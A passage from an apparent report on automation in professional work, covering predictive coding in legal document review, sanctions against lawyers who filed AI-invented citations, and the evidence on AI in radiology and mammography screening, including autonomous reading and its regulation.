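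The earlier trial is a better comparison, because each of its 50 readers saw all 180 cases both with and without the marks. On average, the software made no significant difference. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the results by the reader's skill and how hard the cancer was to detect. With the marks, the 44 less skilled readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, or about 32 more correct decisions in almost 2,000 readings. The six most skilled readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder cancers, or about 13 fewer correct decisions in about 90 readings.

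The finding needs repeating, because six readers are very few and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after looking at the data. It is plausible, though, because the software also did worse on the cancers that people found hard, correctly marking only 4 of those 15 compared with 37 of the 45 easier ones. The best readers therefore had the least to gain from its marks. If they took an unmarked area to be clear, they also had the most to lose, because they could miss hard cancers they would otherwise have found.

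## Lawyers and document review, 2006 to 2026

Radiologists still had to read every image when they used the mammogram software, whereas the software that lawyers adopted in the 2010s is meant to let them leave most documents unread. It mainly replaced work done by junior and temporary lawyers, and the lawyer in charge of the case still had to sign for the result.

### Why email made discovery expensive

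In the discovery stage of an American civil lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over documents that bear on the dispute. One side sends a request, for example for all messages about the destruction of records, and the other side searches its own files. Its lawyers pick out the documents that answer the request and hold back privileged ones, such as confidential legal advice. The side doing the searching usually pays for it and may prefer not to find much.

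Email greatly increased the number of documents to search. In *Electronic Discovery*, published by IAALS, a legal research institute in Denver, the federal magistrate judge James Bredar asks readers to imagine having to find, review and categorise every email, instant message, voicemail and spreadsheet they had created, sent or received. A large company may have to do this for hundreds of employees. In December 2006, amended federal court rules made explicit that discovery covers electronically stored information.

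RAND, a non-profit research organisation, collected cost data from 57 cases at eight very large companies for *Where the Money Goes* (2012). Review, or judging whether each document is relevant or privileged, typically accounted for 73% of the cost of producing documents. Gathering the files accounted for 8%, and processing them, for instance by removing duplicates, for 19%. The companies chose the cases, and RAND warns that the figures may not apply to other litigants.

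Reading speed limits how cheap human review can get. The most optimistic claims RAND found were of reviewers reading 100 documents an hour, or one every 36 seconds. In that time, a trained speed reader can skim about a page and a half and understand half of it. At 50 documents an hour, one person would need 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work, to read 800,000 documents.

Law firms traditionally gave document review to junior associates and charged clients high rates for it. To save money, firms and their clients turned to contract lawyers, whom staffing agencies hire out by the hour, or sent the work to lawyers in India and the Philippines. By 2012, RAND thought contract lawyers' pay in the United States had probably fallen about as far as it would, so any large further saving had to come from reading fewer documents.

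### How technology-assisted review works

Technology-assisted review, also called predictive coding, is software that learns from lawyers' coding of sample documents and ranks or classifies the rest. Suppose a company has 100,000 documents and 10,000 of them are relevant, though nobody knows yet how many are.

A lawyer who understands the case begins by coding a few thousand documents, called the seed set, as relevant or not relevant. The software finds words and combinations of words that are more common in the relevant documents and gives each a weight, much as a spam filter learns from messages that users mark as junk. It then uses these weights to score the remaining documents and rank them from most to least likely to be relevant. Lawyers code another batch, often from the top of the ranking, and the software recalculates the scores. They stop when further rounds hardly change the results.

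The lawyers then choose a cut-off. People usually read the documents above it before handing them over, but read only a sample of those below. Suppose there are 10,000 relevant documents in total, and the lawyers select the top 12,000 documents, of which 8,000 are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review finds, here 8,000 out of 10,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of the selected documents that are relevant, here 8,000 out of 12,000, or 67%. If the lawyers selected 20,000 documents instead, they might find 9,000 relevant ones. Recall would rise to 90% and precision would fall to 45%, and people would have to read 8,000 more documents to find another 1,000 relevant ones.

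In a real case the lawyers don't know how many relevant documents they have missed, so they cannot calculate recall directly. They estimate it by reading a random sample of the documents below the cut-off. If 34 documents in a sample of 1,500 are relevant, the 88,000 documents below the cut-off probably contain about 2,000 relevant ones, so estimated recall is 80%. With a sample of that size, true recall could plausibly be between 75% and 86%.

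*Humans Against the Machines* (Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues, 2020) describes a recall of 75% to 80% as typically good enough for responding to a discovery request. By that standard, a company can meet its obligations while missing 20% to 25% of the relevant documents.

### Testing the software against people

That standard seems less low when compared with how human reviewers perform. RAND describes a study in which seven teams of lawyers, with similar training and the same instructions, judged the same 28,000 documents, which the researchers had grouped into families of similar documents. One team marked 23% of the families as responsive to the request, and another marked 54%.

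*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) is the most influential comparison of people and software. It drew on a 2009 exercise, run by the US government's standards institute, that used 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron. Lawyers wrote seven mock requests for documents. Research teams answered them using whatever mix of software and human effort they chose, and a senior lawyer for each request settled disputes about what was relevant. Separately, law students or professional reviewers read a sample of about 7,000 documents per request. Grossman and Cormack used those samples to estimate how well the reviewers would have done on the whole collection.

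| Request | Recall, people alone | Recall, people with software | Precision, people alone | Precision, people with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial forecasts | 25% | 87% | 13% | 69% |
| Destruction of documents | 37% | 76% | 26% | 84% |
| Football and gambling on it | 79% | 76% | 89% | 91% |
| Average of five requests | 59% | 77% | 32% | 85% |

The difference in average precision was far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in average recall was not statistically significant. On the football request, professional reviewers did as well as the team using software.

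Many of the reviewers' mistakes were plain oversights. Grossman and Cormack looked at 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed on two of the requests, and judged that 65% were relevant on any reasonable reading. One was an email asking a colleague to pay $80 for fantasy football. Informed people might disagree about only 4% of the documents.

People working alone had low precision partly because relevant documents were rare. If 2,000 documents in the collection are relevant and a reviewer wrongly marks 1% of the others as relevant, there will be more than 8,300 false alarms. Precision would be about 19% even if the reviewer found every relevant document.

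The study has weaknesses, and its authors point out some of them. Of the eleven teams, they chose the two they expected to show software at its best, though the result held after a statistical correction for this. Cormack had worked on one of these teams, the University of Waterloo's. The teams could also consult the senior lawyer who would settle disputes, though the reviewers had more detailed written guidance.

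People at Waterloo worked with the software and looked at every document their team submitted. They spent about 30 hours on each request, while reading the whole collection at 50 documents an hour would have taken almost 17,000 hours. Across the five requests, people read an average of 1.9% of the documents. The study is therefore good evidence that skilled people can save a great deal of reading by using software to choose what they read, but not that the software can work without them.

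Keeling and colleagues argue that courts and vendors forgot that limit. They also object that the comparison was unrealistic because nobody reads an entire collection by hand. Lawyers normally narrow it with search terms first, and as of 2020 Keeling and colleagues knew of no study that compared software with that method. They concluded from their own experiments that expert reviewers using predictive coding could reach almost 100% precision, but that the software could not reliably identify the key documents that lawyers later use in depositions or at trial.

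The second finding is plausible, since training a model to find relevant documents doesn't necessarily teach it to recognise the few that could win or lose the case. Keeling and his co-authors, a law firm partner, a lawyer at AT&T and two consultants, have a professional interest in human review, but they also use predictive coding in almost all their cases. Both sides want people to train the software and differ mainly on how much people should read afterwards.

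### How courts came to accept it

In 2011 none of the companies in the RAND study used predictive coding for review, and RAND found no publicised case in which it had been used. Lawyers were reluctant to be the first to defend it before a judge. In February 2012 a magistrate judge, Andrew Peck, approved its use to search more than three million emails in Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe, a sex discrimination case against a large advertising company. This appears to have been the first ruling to approve predictive coding.

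According to Keeling and colleagues, Peck relied on the parties' agreement to use the method, the amount of email, the need to control costs, the openness of the proposed process, and the software's superiority to keyword searches or reading everything. For the last point he drew heavily on the work of Grossman and Cormack, who had thanked him for comments on a draft. But he would not let the company decide in advance to review only the 40,000 highest-ranked emails, because he first wanted to see how many relevant documents the process found and what it cost.

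Three years later, in Rio Tinto v. Vale, Peck called it settled law that courts would let a party use the software on its own documents. In 2016 he refused to force New York City to use it, although he thought it would work better than the city's keyword searches. The side that had to produce the documents therefore still chose the method.

### Lola v. Skadden

The software was less good for the standing of the lawyers who worked beside it. According to *Lola v. Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom* (2015), a ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, David Lola began reviewing documents for the law firm Skadden in April 2012. Lola, a lawyer licensed in California, worked in North Carolina for fifteen months through a staffing agency. He earned $25 an hour for 45 to 55 hours a week, with no higher rate for overtime.

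American employers must normally pay one and a half times the usual rate for hours above 40 a week. At that rate, Lola would have earned an extra $12.50 for each overtime hour, or very roughly $4,000 to $12,000 over the whole job. But the overtime rules exempt licensed lawyers who are practising law. Lola sued in 2013, arguing that his work had not been the practice of law.

Lola said he looked for search terms and sorted documents into categories, all chosen by others, and sometimes blacked out passages following detailed instructions. *Lola v Skadden and the Automation of the Legal Profession*, by Simon, Lindsay and colleagues, reports that he also said software had marked most of the documents before he saw them. His lawyer told the appeals court that the work was "simply oversight of a machine". Judge Raymond Lohier asked why a human being was needed to oversee the machine if the task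 was so perfunctory.

The trial court had dismissed the case in 2014, ruling that any document review counts as legal practice in North Carolina. The Second Circuit disagreed. It looked to North Carolina law because federal law does not define legal practice, and concluded that practising law there requires "at least a modicum of independent legal judgment". Both sides had accepted at the hearing that someone whose tasks a machine could do entirely is not practising law. As Lola described the job, a machine could have done his work, so the court revived his claim.

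The ruling left open the possibility that some document review is legal work. The court had to assume that Lola's description of his work was true, and the case settled before anyone tested it. In December 2015 a federal judge in New York ruled against William Henig, another contract reviewer who had claimed overtime, because Henig's decisions about relevance and privilege had involved some legal judgement.

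Even so, Lola's case put contract reviewers in an awkward position. To earn overtime, they had to show that their work required no professional judgement, while the firm that hired them cheaply had to insist that they were practising a profession. A licence had helped them get the job, but it no longer guaranteed that the law would treat it as professional work. In Abbott's terms, the court had used what a machine could do to draw a boundary of the profession's jurisdiction.

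Simon and colleagues expect that boundary to move as machines improve, taking more tasks out of legal practice. That follows if courts apply the reasoning literally, but the parties' agreement at the hearing is weak support for such a broad rule. Applied to software that can draft a contract, the rule could exclude from legal practice work that clients and courts plainly regard as a lawyer's.

The settlement came to $75,000 for Lola and two other reviewers, and his share was probably about $7,500. Lola told a reporter that nobody wanted to hire a contract lawyer who had sued his last employer.

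### The lawyer who signs

A lawyer in charge of the case has to sign the response to a discovery request. Under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signature certifies that the response is proper to the best of the lawyer's knowledge "formed after a reasonable inquiry". A judge can penalise a lawyer who signs without making that inquiry. The signing lawyer has this duty whether associates, contract reviewers or software sorted the documents.

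The lawyer who signs the certificate has to answer for the review process: how the team defined relevance, who coded the seed set, where they placed the cut-off and what the sample showed. Signing does not mean that someone has read every document. In Da Silva Moore, the plaintiffs argued that the company's lawyers would have to certify that the production was complete, and Peck rejected this argument.

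This arrangement can leave the signing lawyer with more real authority than it might seem to. Sampling partly avoids the problem of Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior, because a lawyer who reads 1,500 documents learns something about all 88,000 below the cut-off and can still move it. A reviewer like Lola saw far more documents but had no say over the categories. But the signing lawyer's control becomes nominal if the lawyer accepts a vendor's recall figure without knowing how the vendor produced it.

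A lawyer's signature is also little assurance if the client withholds information. In 2008 a judge in San Diego ordered the chipmaker Qualcomm to pay more than $8 million after it failed to hand over tens of thousands of relevant documents in a patent case. She also referred six of its outside lawyers to the state bar. Two years later she decided not to sanction the lawyers because their mistakes were not made in bad faith.

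### The 2011 forecasts and what followed

In March 2011 The New York Times published an article headlined "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software". Mike Lynch, the founder of the software company Autonomy, told the newspaper that one lawyer would be enough for document work that had once needed 500.

The profession as a whole kept growing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that between 2010 and 2024, jobs for lawyers rose by about 19%, from 728,000 to 865,000, and jobs for paralegals rose by about 47%, from 256,000 to 376,000. These comparisons are approximate because the Bureau changed its methods, and demand for legal work grew for many reasons unrelated to software.

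Lynch's forecast had some basis as a claim about reading, since people in Grossman and Cormack's study read only about one-fiftieth of the collection. But reading documents was a small part of lawyers' work. In *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, the law professor Dana Remus and the economist Frank Levy used billing records and found that document review took only about 4% of lawyers' time at large firms, partly because those firms had already sent much of it elsewhere. They estimated that adopting all the new legal technology at once would cut lawyers' hours by 13%. On a more realistic schedule, hours would fall by 2.5% a year for five years, if nothing else changed. These estimates predate generative AI, so they are a poor guide to what current systems could do.

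The loss fell mainly on contract reviewers, whom official statistics do not count separately. Keeling and colleagues cite one job site that had more than 14,000 contract lawyers looking for work in about 2014. The site later reported that the need for large numbers of reviewers had shrunk as the technology improved, while demand had grown for people more skilled at managing electronic evidence. These specialists collect data, run the software and test its results. This evidence comes from a single site, but it fits Autor and Thompson's account of what happens when the easier tasks are automated.

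### Generative review

Since about 2023, law firms have also been able to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A lawyer describes the case and the relevant issues in ordinary language. The model uses this description to classify each document and writes a short explanation. Lawyers compare the results on a sample with their own coding, revise the instructions and run the model on the rest. They no longer have to code thousands of documents to train the system, but they still have to code a sample to find out whether it works.

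Contract reviewers were already cheap. At Lola's $25 an hour, the wage cost is 50 cents a document for someone who reviews 50 documents an hour, and 25 cents for someone who reviews 100. The client pays more because the law firm or agency adds its own charges. Some vendors of generative review charge by the document and others include it in a wider subscription, so their prices are hard to compare with these figures. In October 2025 Relativity, whose software Lola had used, announced that it would include its generative review tools in the standard price of its cloud service from early 2026. A customer with such a subscription has little financial reason to limit how many documents it reviews with the model.

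Vendors also publicise how many documents their systems have processed. These totals are weak evidence about jobs because they do not show how many of the documents people later read, or whether anyone would otherwise have paid a person to read them.

The written explanations may help a reviewer check a decision quickly, but they could also make a wrong decision more persuasive. The greater risk is probably in the documents that the model classes as irrelevant, because people may never open them. Film readers in the mammography experiment at least had the unmarked films in front of them.

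### Why cheaper review may not mean cheaper lawsuits

A company that can review documents for less might spend less on its lawsuits, or its opponents might request more documents. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, expect much of the saving to disappear in this way. Winning a case depends on doing better than the other side, so when both sides become more productive, each may have to do more work to keep its position. A party can also gain by raising its opponent's costs, because the side with higher costs tends to settle on worse terms. It can request far more documents than it needs, or bury the useful ones among thousands of others when it hands over its own.

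As in earlier cases of automation, lower costs can increase demand, but here much of the demand comes from an opponent instead of a customer. If the cost of reviewing a document falls by 80% and each side asks for five times as many, the total bill stays the same. Federal rules limit discovery to what is proportionate to the case, which should restrain such requests. But Curl and colleagues point out that judges may allow broader requests once each document costs less to review.

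Curl and colleagues' historical evidence is suggestive at best, and they acknowledge that the evidence on discovery is too limited for firm claims about cause. In cases with legal fees above $250,000, the average yearly litigation costs of large American companies rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, or by roughly 40% after inflation. Digital records did not make litigation cheap in those years. But the figures end before courts accepted predictive coding, so they are too early to show whether opponents absorbed the savings from it.

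They also expect human decision-makers to become the bottleneck. They cite legal scholar Yonathan Arbel's rough forecast that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. State courts have already had a similar increase in debt collection lawsuits, which grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. Over 70% of defendants lose because they never respond, and some courts have handed cases to assistants. Judges in such courts keep their formal authority but have little time to check whether a particular claim is sound.

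### Invented citations

Court filings offer a clearer test of whether a lawyer's signature means the lawyer has checked the work. Under Rule 11, which covers filings other than discovery papers, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and law. Language models sometimes invent court decisions with plausible names and quotations, but anyone who searches for such a case in a legal database will not find it.

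In Mata v. Avianca, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research and cited six decisions that did not exist. He was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca did not check the citations. When the airline's lawyers said they could not find the cases, the two men stood by the citations. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using AI for help was not improper in itself, but that lawyers had to make sure their filings were accurate.

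The ruling received worldwide publicity, yet lawyers kept citing invented cases, including at large firms. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers over a filing against Walmart in which eight of the nine cited cases were fictitious. He fined the lawyer who drafted it $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined the other two $1,000 each for letting their signatures go on it without reading it. That May, in a California insurance case, a retired judge wrote that invented cases had almost persuaded him, and he ordered two firms to pay about $31,000. One firm had sent the other an AI-assisted outline, and nobody at either firm had checked the citations.

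In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines did not deter lawyers enough and instead disqualified three lawyers from a case. By late that year, the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected several hundred decisions from around the world that dealt with invented material, and many involved people who represented themselves. His collection contains only cases that someone caught and a court addressed, so it cannot show what share of lawyers fail to check their citations.

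The penalties show that courts will hold the signer responsible even when a colleague or a machine did the work. Courts have a much better chance of catching unchecked work in citations than in discovery, because an opponent can look up a cited case in a minute but cannot see the relevant emails that fell below the software's cut-off. Unless the lawyers disclose how they tested the software, or a missing document turns up elsewhere, the other side has little way of knowing whether the signer checked.

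## Radiology since the 2016 prediction of its end

Many people took the 2011 forecasts about document review, which is one task, as forecasts about lawyers, and much the same happened with radiologists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it completely obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. The New Republic also quotes a qualification that later accounts often drop: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

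The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room when Hinton spoke, separates the prediction that AI would take over the task of diagnosis from images from the advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on the subject of the prediction, but the advice also depended on many things outside his field.

Hinton has since made much the same distinction. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected a radiologist and AI to interpret most images together. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he put his error at about a factor of three, which would move the date from 2021 to about 2031.

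### The record to late 2026

American radiology has grown since 2016. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the figures below for staff, pay, vacancies and caseload. The number of training posts comes from Mousa, and the information on reporting delays comes from *Hospital CEO ready to replace radiologists with AI* (Radiology Business, 2026). The number of AI devices in 2016 comes from Issue Number One, a student journalism site in New York, and the number in 2026 comes from Knowable Magazine.

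| Measure, United States | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Active radiologists | Up about 10% | Past ten years |
| Average pay | $571,000, up 9% in a year | 2025 |
| Job postings | 7,469, of which 1,470 had been open for over 60 days | May 2026 |
| Training posts offered | 1,208, a record, up 4% in a year | 2025 |
| Caseload | Up 25% | 2018 to early 2025 |
| Time taken to report a scan | More than doubled | About a decade |
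| AI devices for radiology | From 25 to about 1,050 | 2016 to early 2026 |

The number of radiologists is a poor measure of demand because it changes slowly. Training often takes five or six years, so someone who ignored Hinton's advice in 2016 would have qualified in about 2021 or 2022. Pay and vacancies respond faster, but those figures also need careful interpretation. The vacancy count comes from a recruitment company, and there is no earlier count to compare it with. Mousa puts average pay at $520,000, apparently for the year before the figure in the table. That is 48% more than in 2015, but consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the same period, so real pay rose by only about a tenth.

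The reporting delays are the clearest sign of a shortage. Researchers at the Neiman Health Policy Institute, which studies the economics of radiology, think the delays show that the workforce is at maximum capacity. More than a thousand AI devices had evidently not relieved the shortage. One reason is that many radiologists hardly used them. Issue Number One reports that only about 30% of American radiologists used AI routinely in 2025.

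### Narrow tools and unfamiliar hospitals

Most of these devices detect one finding in one type of image. A program that detects lung nodules on a chest CT, for example, may not flag a broken rib in the same image. Mousa explains that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of programs to cover even a modest part of a day's work. About 60% of the devices deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which together account for a minority of American scans.

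The programs can also do worse in a hospital that did not supply their training images, because scanners, settings and patients differ. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points. In 2024, 38% of the models whose makers reported the number of test sites had been tested at only one hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

Better AI is already removing the first of these limits. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared chest X-ray software derived from a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The software locates lung nodules, collapsed lungs and several other abnormalities. Other companies have software that drafts the radiologist's report. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation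 for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reported that the FDA had given its "breakthrough" designation to Aidoc's program for chest X-rays. A rival product from Harrison.ai later received the same designation, according to the company statement *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation speeds up the agency's review but does not allow a company to sell the product.

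Weaker results in new hospitals are harder to rule out, because broad training does not prove that a program works with a particular scanner. In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition from Harrison.ai to exempt some kinds of radiology software from review under certain conditions. One reason, Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, was that the agency had put on hold every application it eventually cleared in one product category over several years. Each hold was due partly to weaknesses in the performance tests or their results. Many of those applicants had already won clearance for a similar product.

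### The rest of a radiologist's day

A 2012 study followed staff radiologists at three hospitals and found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, checking other doctors' requests, teaching and discussing results. People often cite this figure to explain why AI has not replaced radiologists.

The figure limits the possible job losses, but they could still be large. If AI did all the reading and the remaining 64% of the work took as long as before, each radiologist could handle 1/0.64 = 1.56 times as many patients, and demand would have to grow by 56% to keep every radiologist employed. Some radiologists now work remotely and do little except read. If AI did the reading for one who spends 90% of the day on it, that radiologist could handle ten times as many patients.

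Better AI would also weaken this explanation, because language models can increasingly check requests, summarise a patient's history and draft messages to other doctors. They cannot guide a needle into a tumour, so radiologists who perform procedures are better protected from automation than those who work from a screen.

### Growing demand for scans

Older people have at least twice as many scans as the rest of the population, and baby boomers are now over 65 or close to it. Doctors also order scans to save time. Eric Christensen of the Neiman Institute told Issue Number One that a busy emergency doctor may find it easier to send a patient for a scan than to do a full physical exam.

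If the 25% rise in caseload is in total scans, and the number of radiologists grew by about 7% over the same seven years, each radiologist now reads about 17% more scans on average. AI may add to this demand by making scans quicker and cheaper, as digital images did in the 2000s.

Better AI therefore strengthens this explanation, up to a point. More scans mean more work for radiologists only if a radiologist has to read each one. If software could report half of them without a radiologist, the number of scans would have to double for radiologists to have as much to read as before.

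### Law, payment and malpractice insurance

American regulation mostly keeps a radiologist involved in every scan. The FDA distinguishes assistive tools, whose output a qualified person must confirm, from autonomous tools, whose output needs no confirmation. Mousa explains that the maker of an assistive tool must show that the tool performs as well as one already on the market. The maker of an autonomous tool must also prove that the tool will reject images it cannot interpret reliably.

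The best-known autonomous tool is IDx-DR, which has checked photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes since 2018. It is only for adults who have not already been diagnosed with this damage, and it must refer patients to a specialist if their photographs are poor.

Payment is a second obstacle. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan's interpretation only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that let software read scans alone would lose that income.

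Malpractice insurance also discourages clinics from using AI without a physician's review. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers fear that one faulty program could harm many patients at once. According to Mousa, standard contracts now often cover only interpretations that a licensed physician has reviewed. The insurer Berkley has a clause called the "Absolute AI Exclusion". IDx-DR's maker solved the problem by promising to compensate clinics for the program's errors if they use it exactly as the FDA permits.

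Better AI does not remove any of these obstacles by itself. It can provide evidence for changing the rules, but the FDA, Medicare and the insurers would have to act on it. Until they do, American hospitals have strong reasons to keep a radiologist's name on the report, even if the software is more accurate.

### How radiologists use a machine's advice

The medical argument for requiring a radiologist's signature is that the radiologist will catch the software's mistakes. This argument is most convincing if radiologists and software do better together than either does alone, but the experiments provide limited evidence that they do.

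In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the AI predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The predictions tended to improve diagnoses when the AI was confident and worsen them when it was uncertain.

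When the radiologists combined the AI's estimates with their own, they gave the AI's too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent evidence, although both were based on the same image. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds, sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI's estimate is also 80%. If it were based on separate evidence, the radiologist could multiply the two odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. If it is based on the same shadow, the radiologist's estimate should stay at 80%.

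Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI help. If that holds outside the experiment, requiring a radiologist to confirm every AI reading could make some diagnoses worse. But radiologists who use one program for years may learn when to trust it, which a short experiment cannot show.

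An average can also hide large differences between radiologists. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) describes an experiment with 140 radiologists and 15 chest conditions in which some radiologists did meaningfully worse with AI than without it. Experience, specialty and familiarity with AI did not predict who would benefit, so a hospital could not use CVs to choose its best reviewers.

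Other radiologists have trusted AI too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
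| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the best group got fewer than half the cases right after a wrong suggestion. The gap in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions overstates the harm, because part of it comes from correct suggestions helping. Wrong suggestions were also more common than they should be with a good commercial system, though radiologists might be less alert if errors were rarer.

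These results are consistent with Agarwal's, because people can give advice too little weight on average and still follow it in the cases where it is wrong.

### The Swedish trial and the second reader

The best evidence that AI can improve screening comes from a randomised Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common, though that difference could be due to chance. Beger and colleagues cite earlier results from the trial showing that radiologists did 44% less reading.

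Two radiologists normally read every Swedish screening mammogram. In the AI group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Only those with the highest score went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. This cut the number of readings by 44%, from 200 to 112 for every 100 women.

The trial therefore compared readings by two radiologists with AI-supported readings that, for most women, involved only one radiologist. It had no group read by a single radiologist without AI, so it cannot show how much AI improved one radiologist's reading. It also had no group read by AI alone. American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so AI would not spare them a second reading, though it might still help them find more cancers.

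For most women in the AI group, the software also replaced a second radiologist who could have disagreed with the first. If it gave a cancer a low risk score, detection depended on one radiologist who had already seen that score. In the British experiment with older mammogram software, readers missed more cancers when the program had not marked them. The Swedish radiologists may have made some such mistakes, but AI-supported screening still found more cancers overall.

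Other studies support this. Beger and colleagues cite a British trial that replaced the second reader with AI and found equivalent accuracy with 46% less human reading. A German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. The study was not randomised, and the radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed.

### The dispute over reading without a radiologist

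Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. At a forum in March 2026, he said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", if hospitals were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. He wanted New York to let AI do the first reading of mammograms, with radiologists checking only those it flagged as abnormal, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*. He expected major savings and better access to screening.

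Another hospital chief at the forum, David Lubarsky, said the AI his hospital system used was better than people. He said that when it cleared a woman who was not at high risk, it was wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. That error rate is low partly because breast cancer is rare. At the rates in the German study, screening finds about 60 cancers in every 10,000 women, so a program that cleared everyone would be wrong only about 60 times in 10,000. The share of cancers the AI misses would be more informative.

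Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, report that, in a Norwegian study, sending a radiologist only the examinations AI rated as high-risk could cut human reading by about 70%. It would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. The researchers tested the rule on 30,724 past examinations, so it did not affect any woman's care.

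Radiologists reacted angrily to Katz's proposal. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading would immediately harm and kill patients, though he gave no figures. The union Doctors Council (2026), whose members work in Katz's hospitals, called for AI that strengthens doctors' judgement without replacing it. Jack Brunner, who heads radiology for the Los Angeles County health department that Katz used to run, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*.

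Seth gave a more detailed answer in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*. If the software missed a cancer, the hospital, the referring doctor and the vendor could each blame another, and vendors' terms already disclaim responsibility for diagnosis. Seth also argued that the savings would be small, since radiologists' salaries are less than 1% of hospitals' operating costs. Everyone in this dispute had an interest in the outcome. Katz has a budget to balance, his critics' profession was at stake, and Seth works for a company that sells software to radiologists.

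Radiologists had for years opposed letting AI read scans on its own. In 2020 the two main American radiology societies asked the FDA to hold off on creating a regulatory route for this (Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). They thought AI as safe as a physician was a long way off.

European regulators moved sooner, clearing Oxipit's ChestLink in 2022 to read chest X-rays without a radiologist, according to The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*. ChestLink writes reports only for X-rays in which it detects nothing abnormal and leaves the rest to radiologists.

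In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara won a similar clearance for breast screening. Its software can report clearly normal mammograms alone, while at least one radiologist reads each of the others. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the main study Vara cites is the German one, in which radiologists still read the images. That study is therefore only indirect evidence for the use that regulators have approved.

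Vara says that after installation a second system monitors each site for changes in equipment, cancer detection and the number of women recalled, and returns the site to full human reading if the results move outside set limits. This should catch a sudden fault, such as one that follows a change of scanner, but a small loss of accuracy is harder to detect. A site that screens 1,000 women a month finds about six cancers, so one fewer could easily be chance. A cancer in an unread mammogram may also not be found until the woman has symptoms or attends her next screening. Vara does not expect screening programmes to switch at once, because many national guidelines do not yet allow it.

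In January 2026 the FDA confirmed that it still oversees software that analyses medical images to recommend a diagnosis, according to the American College of Radiology. California went further in September, when its governor signed AB 1979. From January 2027, the law will bar health facilities from using AI to independently perform work that requires a clinical licence, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. By contrast, a model bill drafted by the Cicero Institute, a think tank, would let AI perform clinical functions under supervision (*AI Clinical Services Act*, 2026).

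### Three forecasts for 2035

Beger, Korchi and Agten disagree about where this will lead. Each independently wrote a job description for a radiologist in 2035. Korchi and Agten are radiologists, and Beger works for GE HealthCare, which makes scanners.

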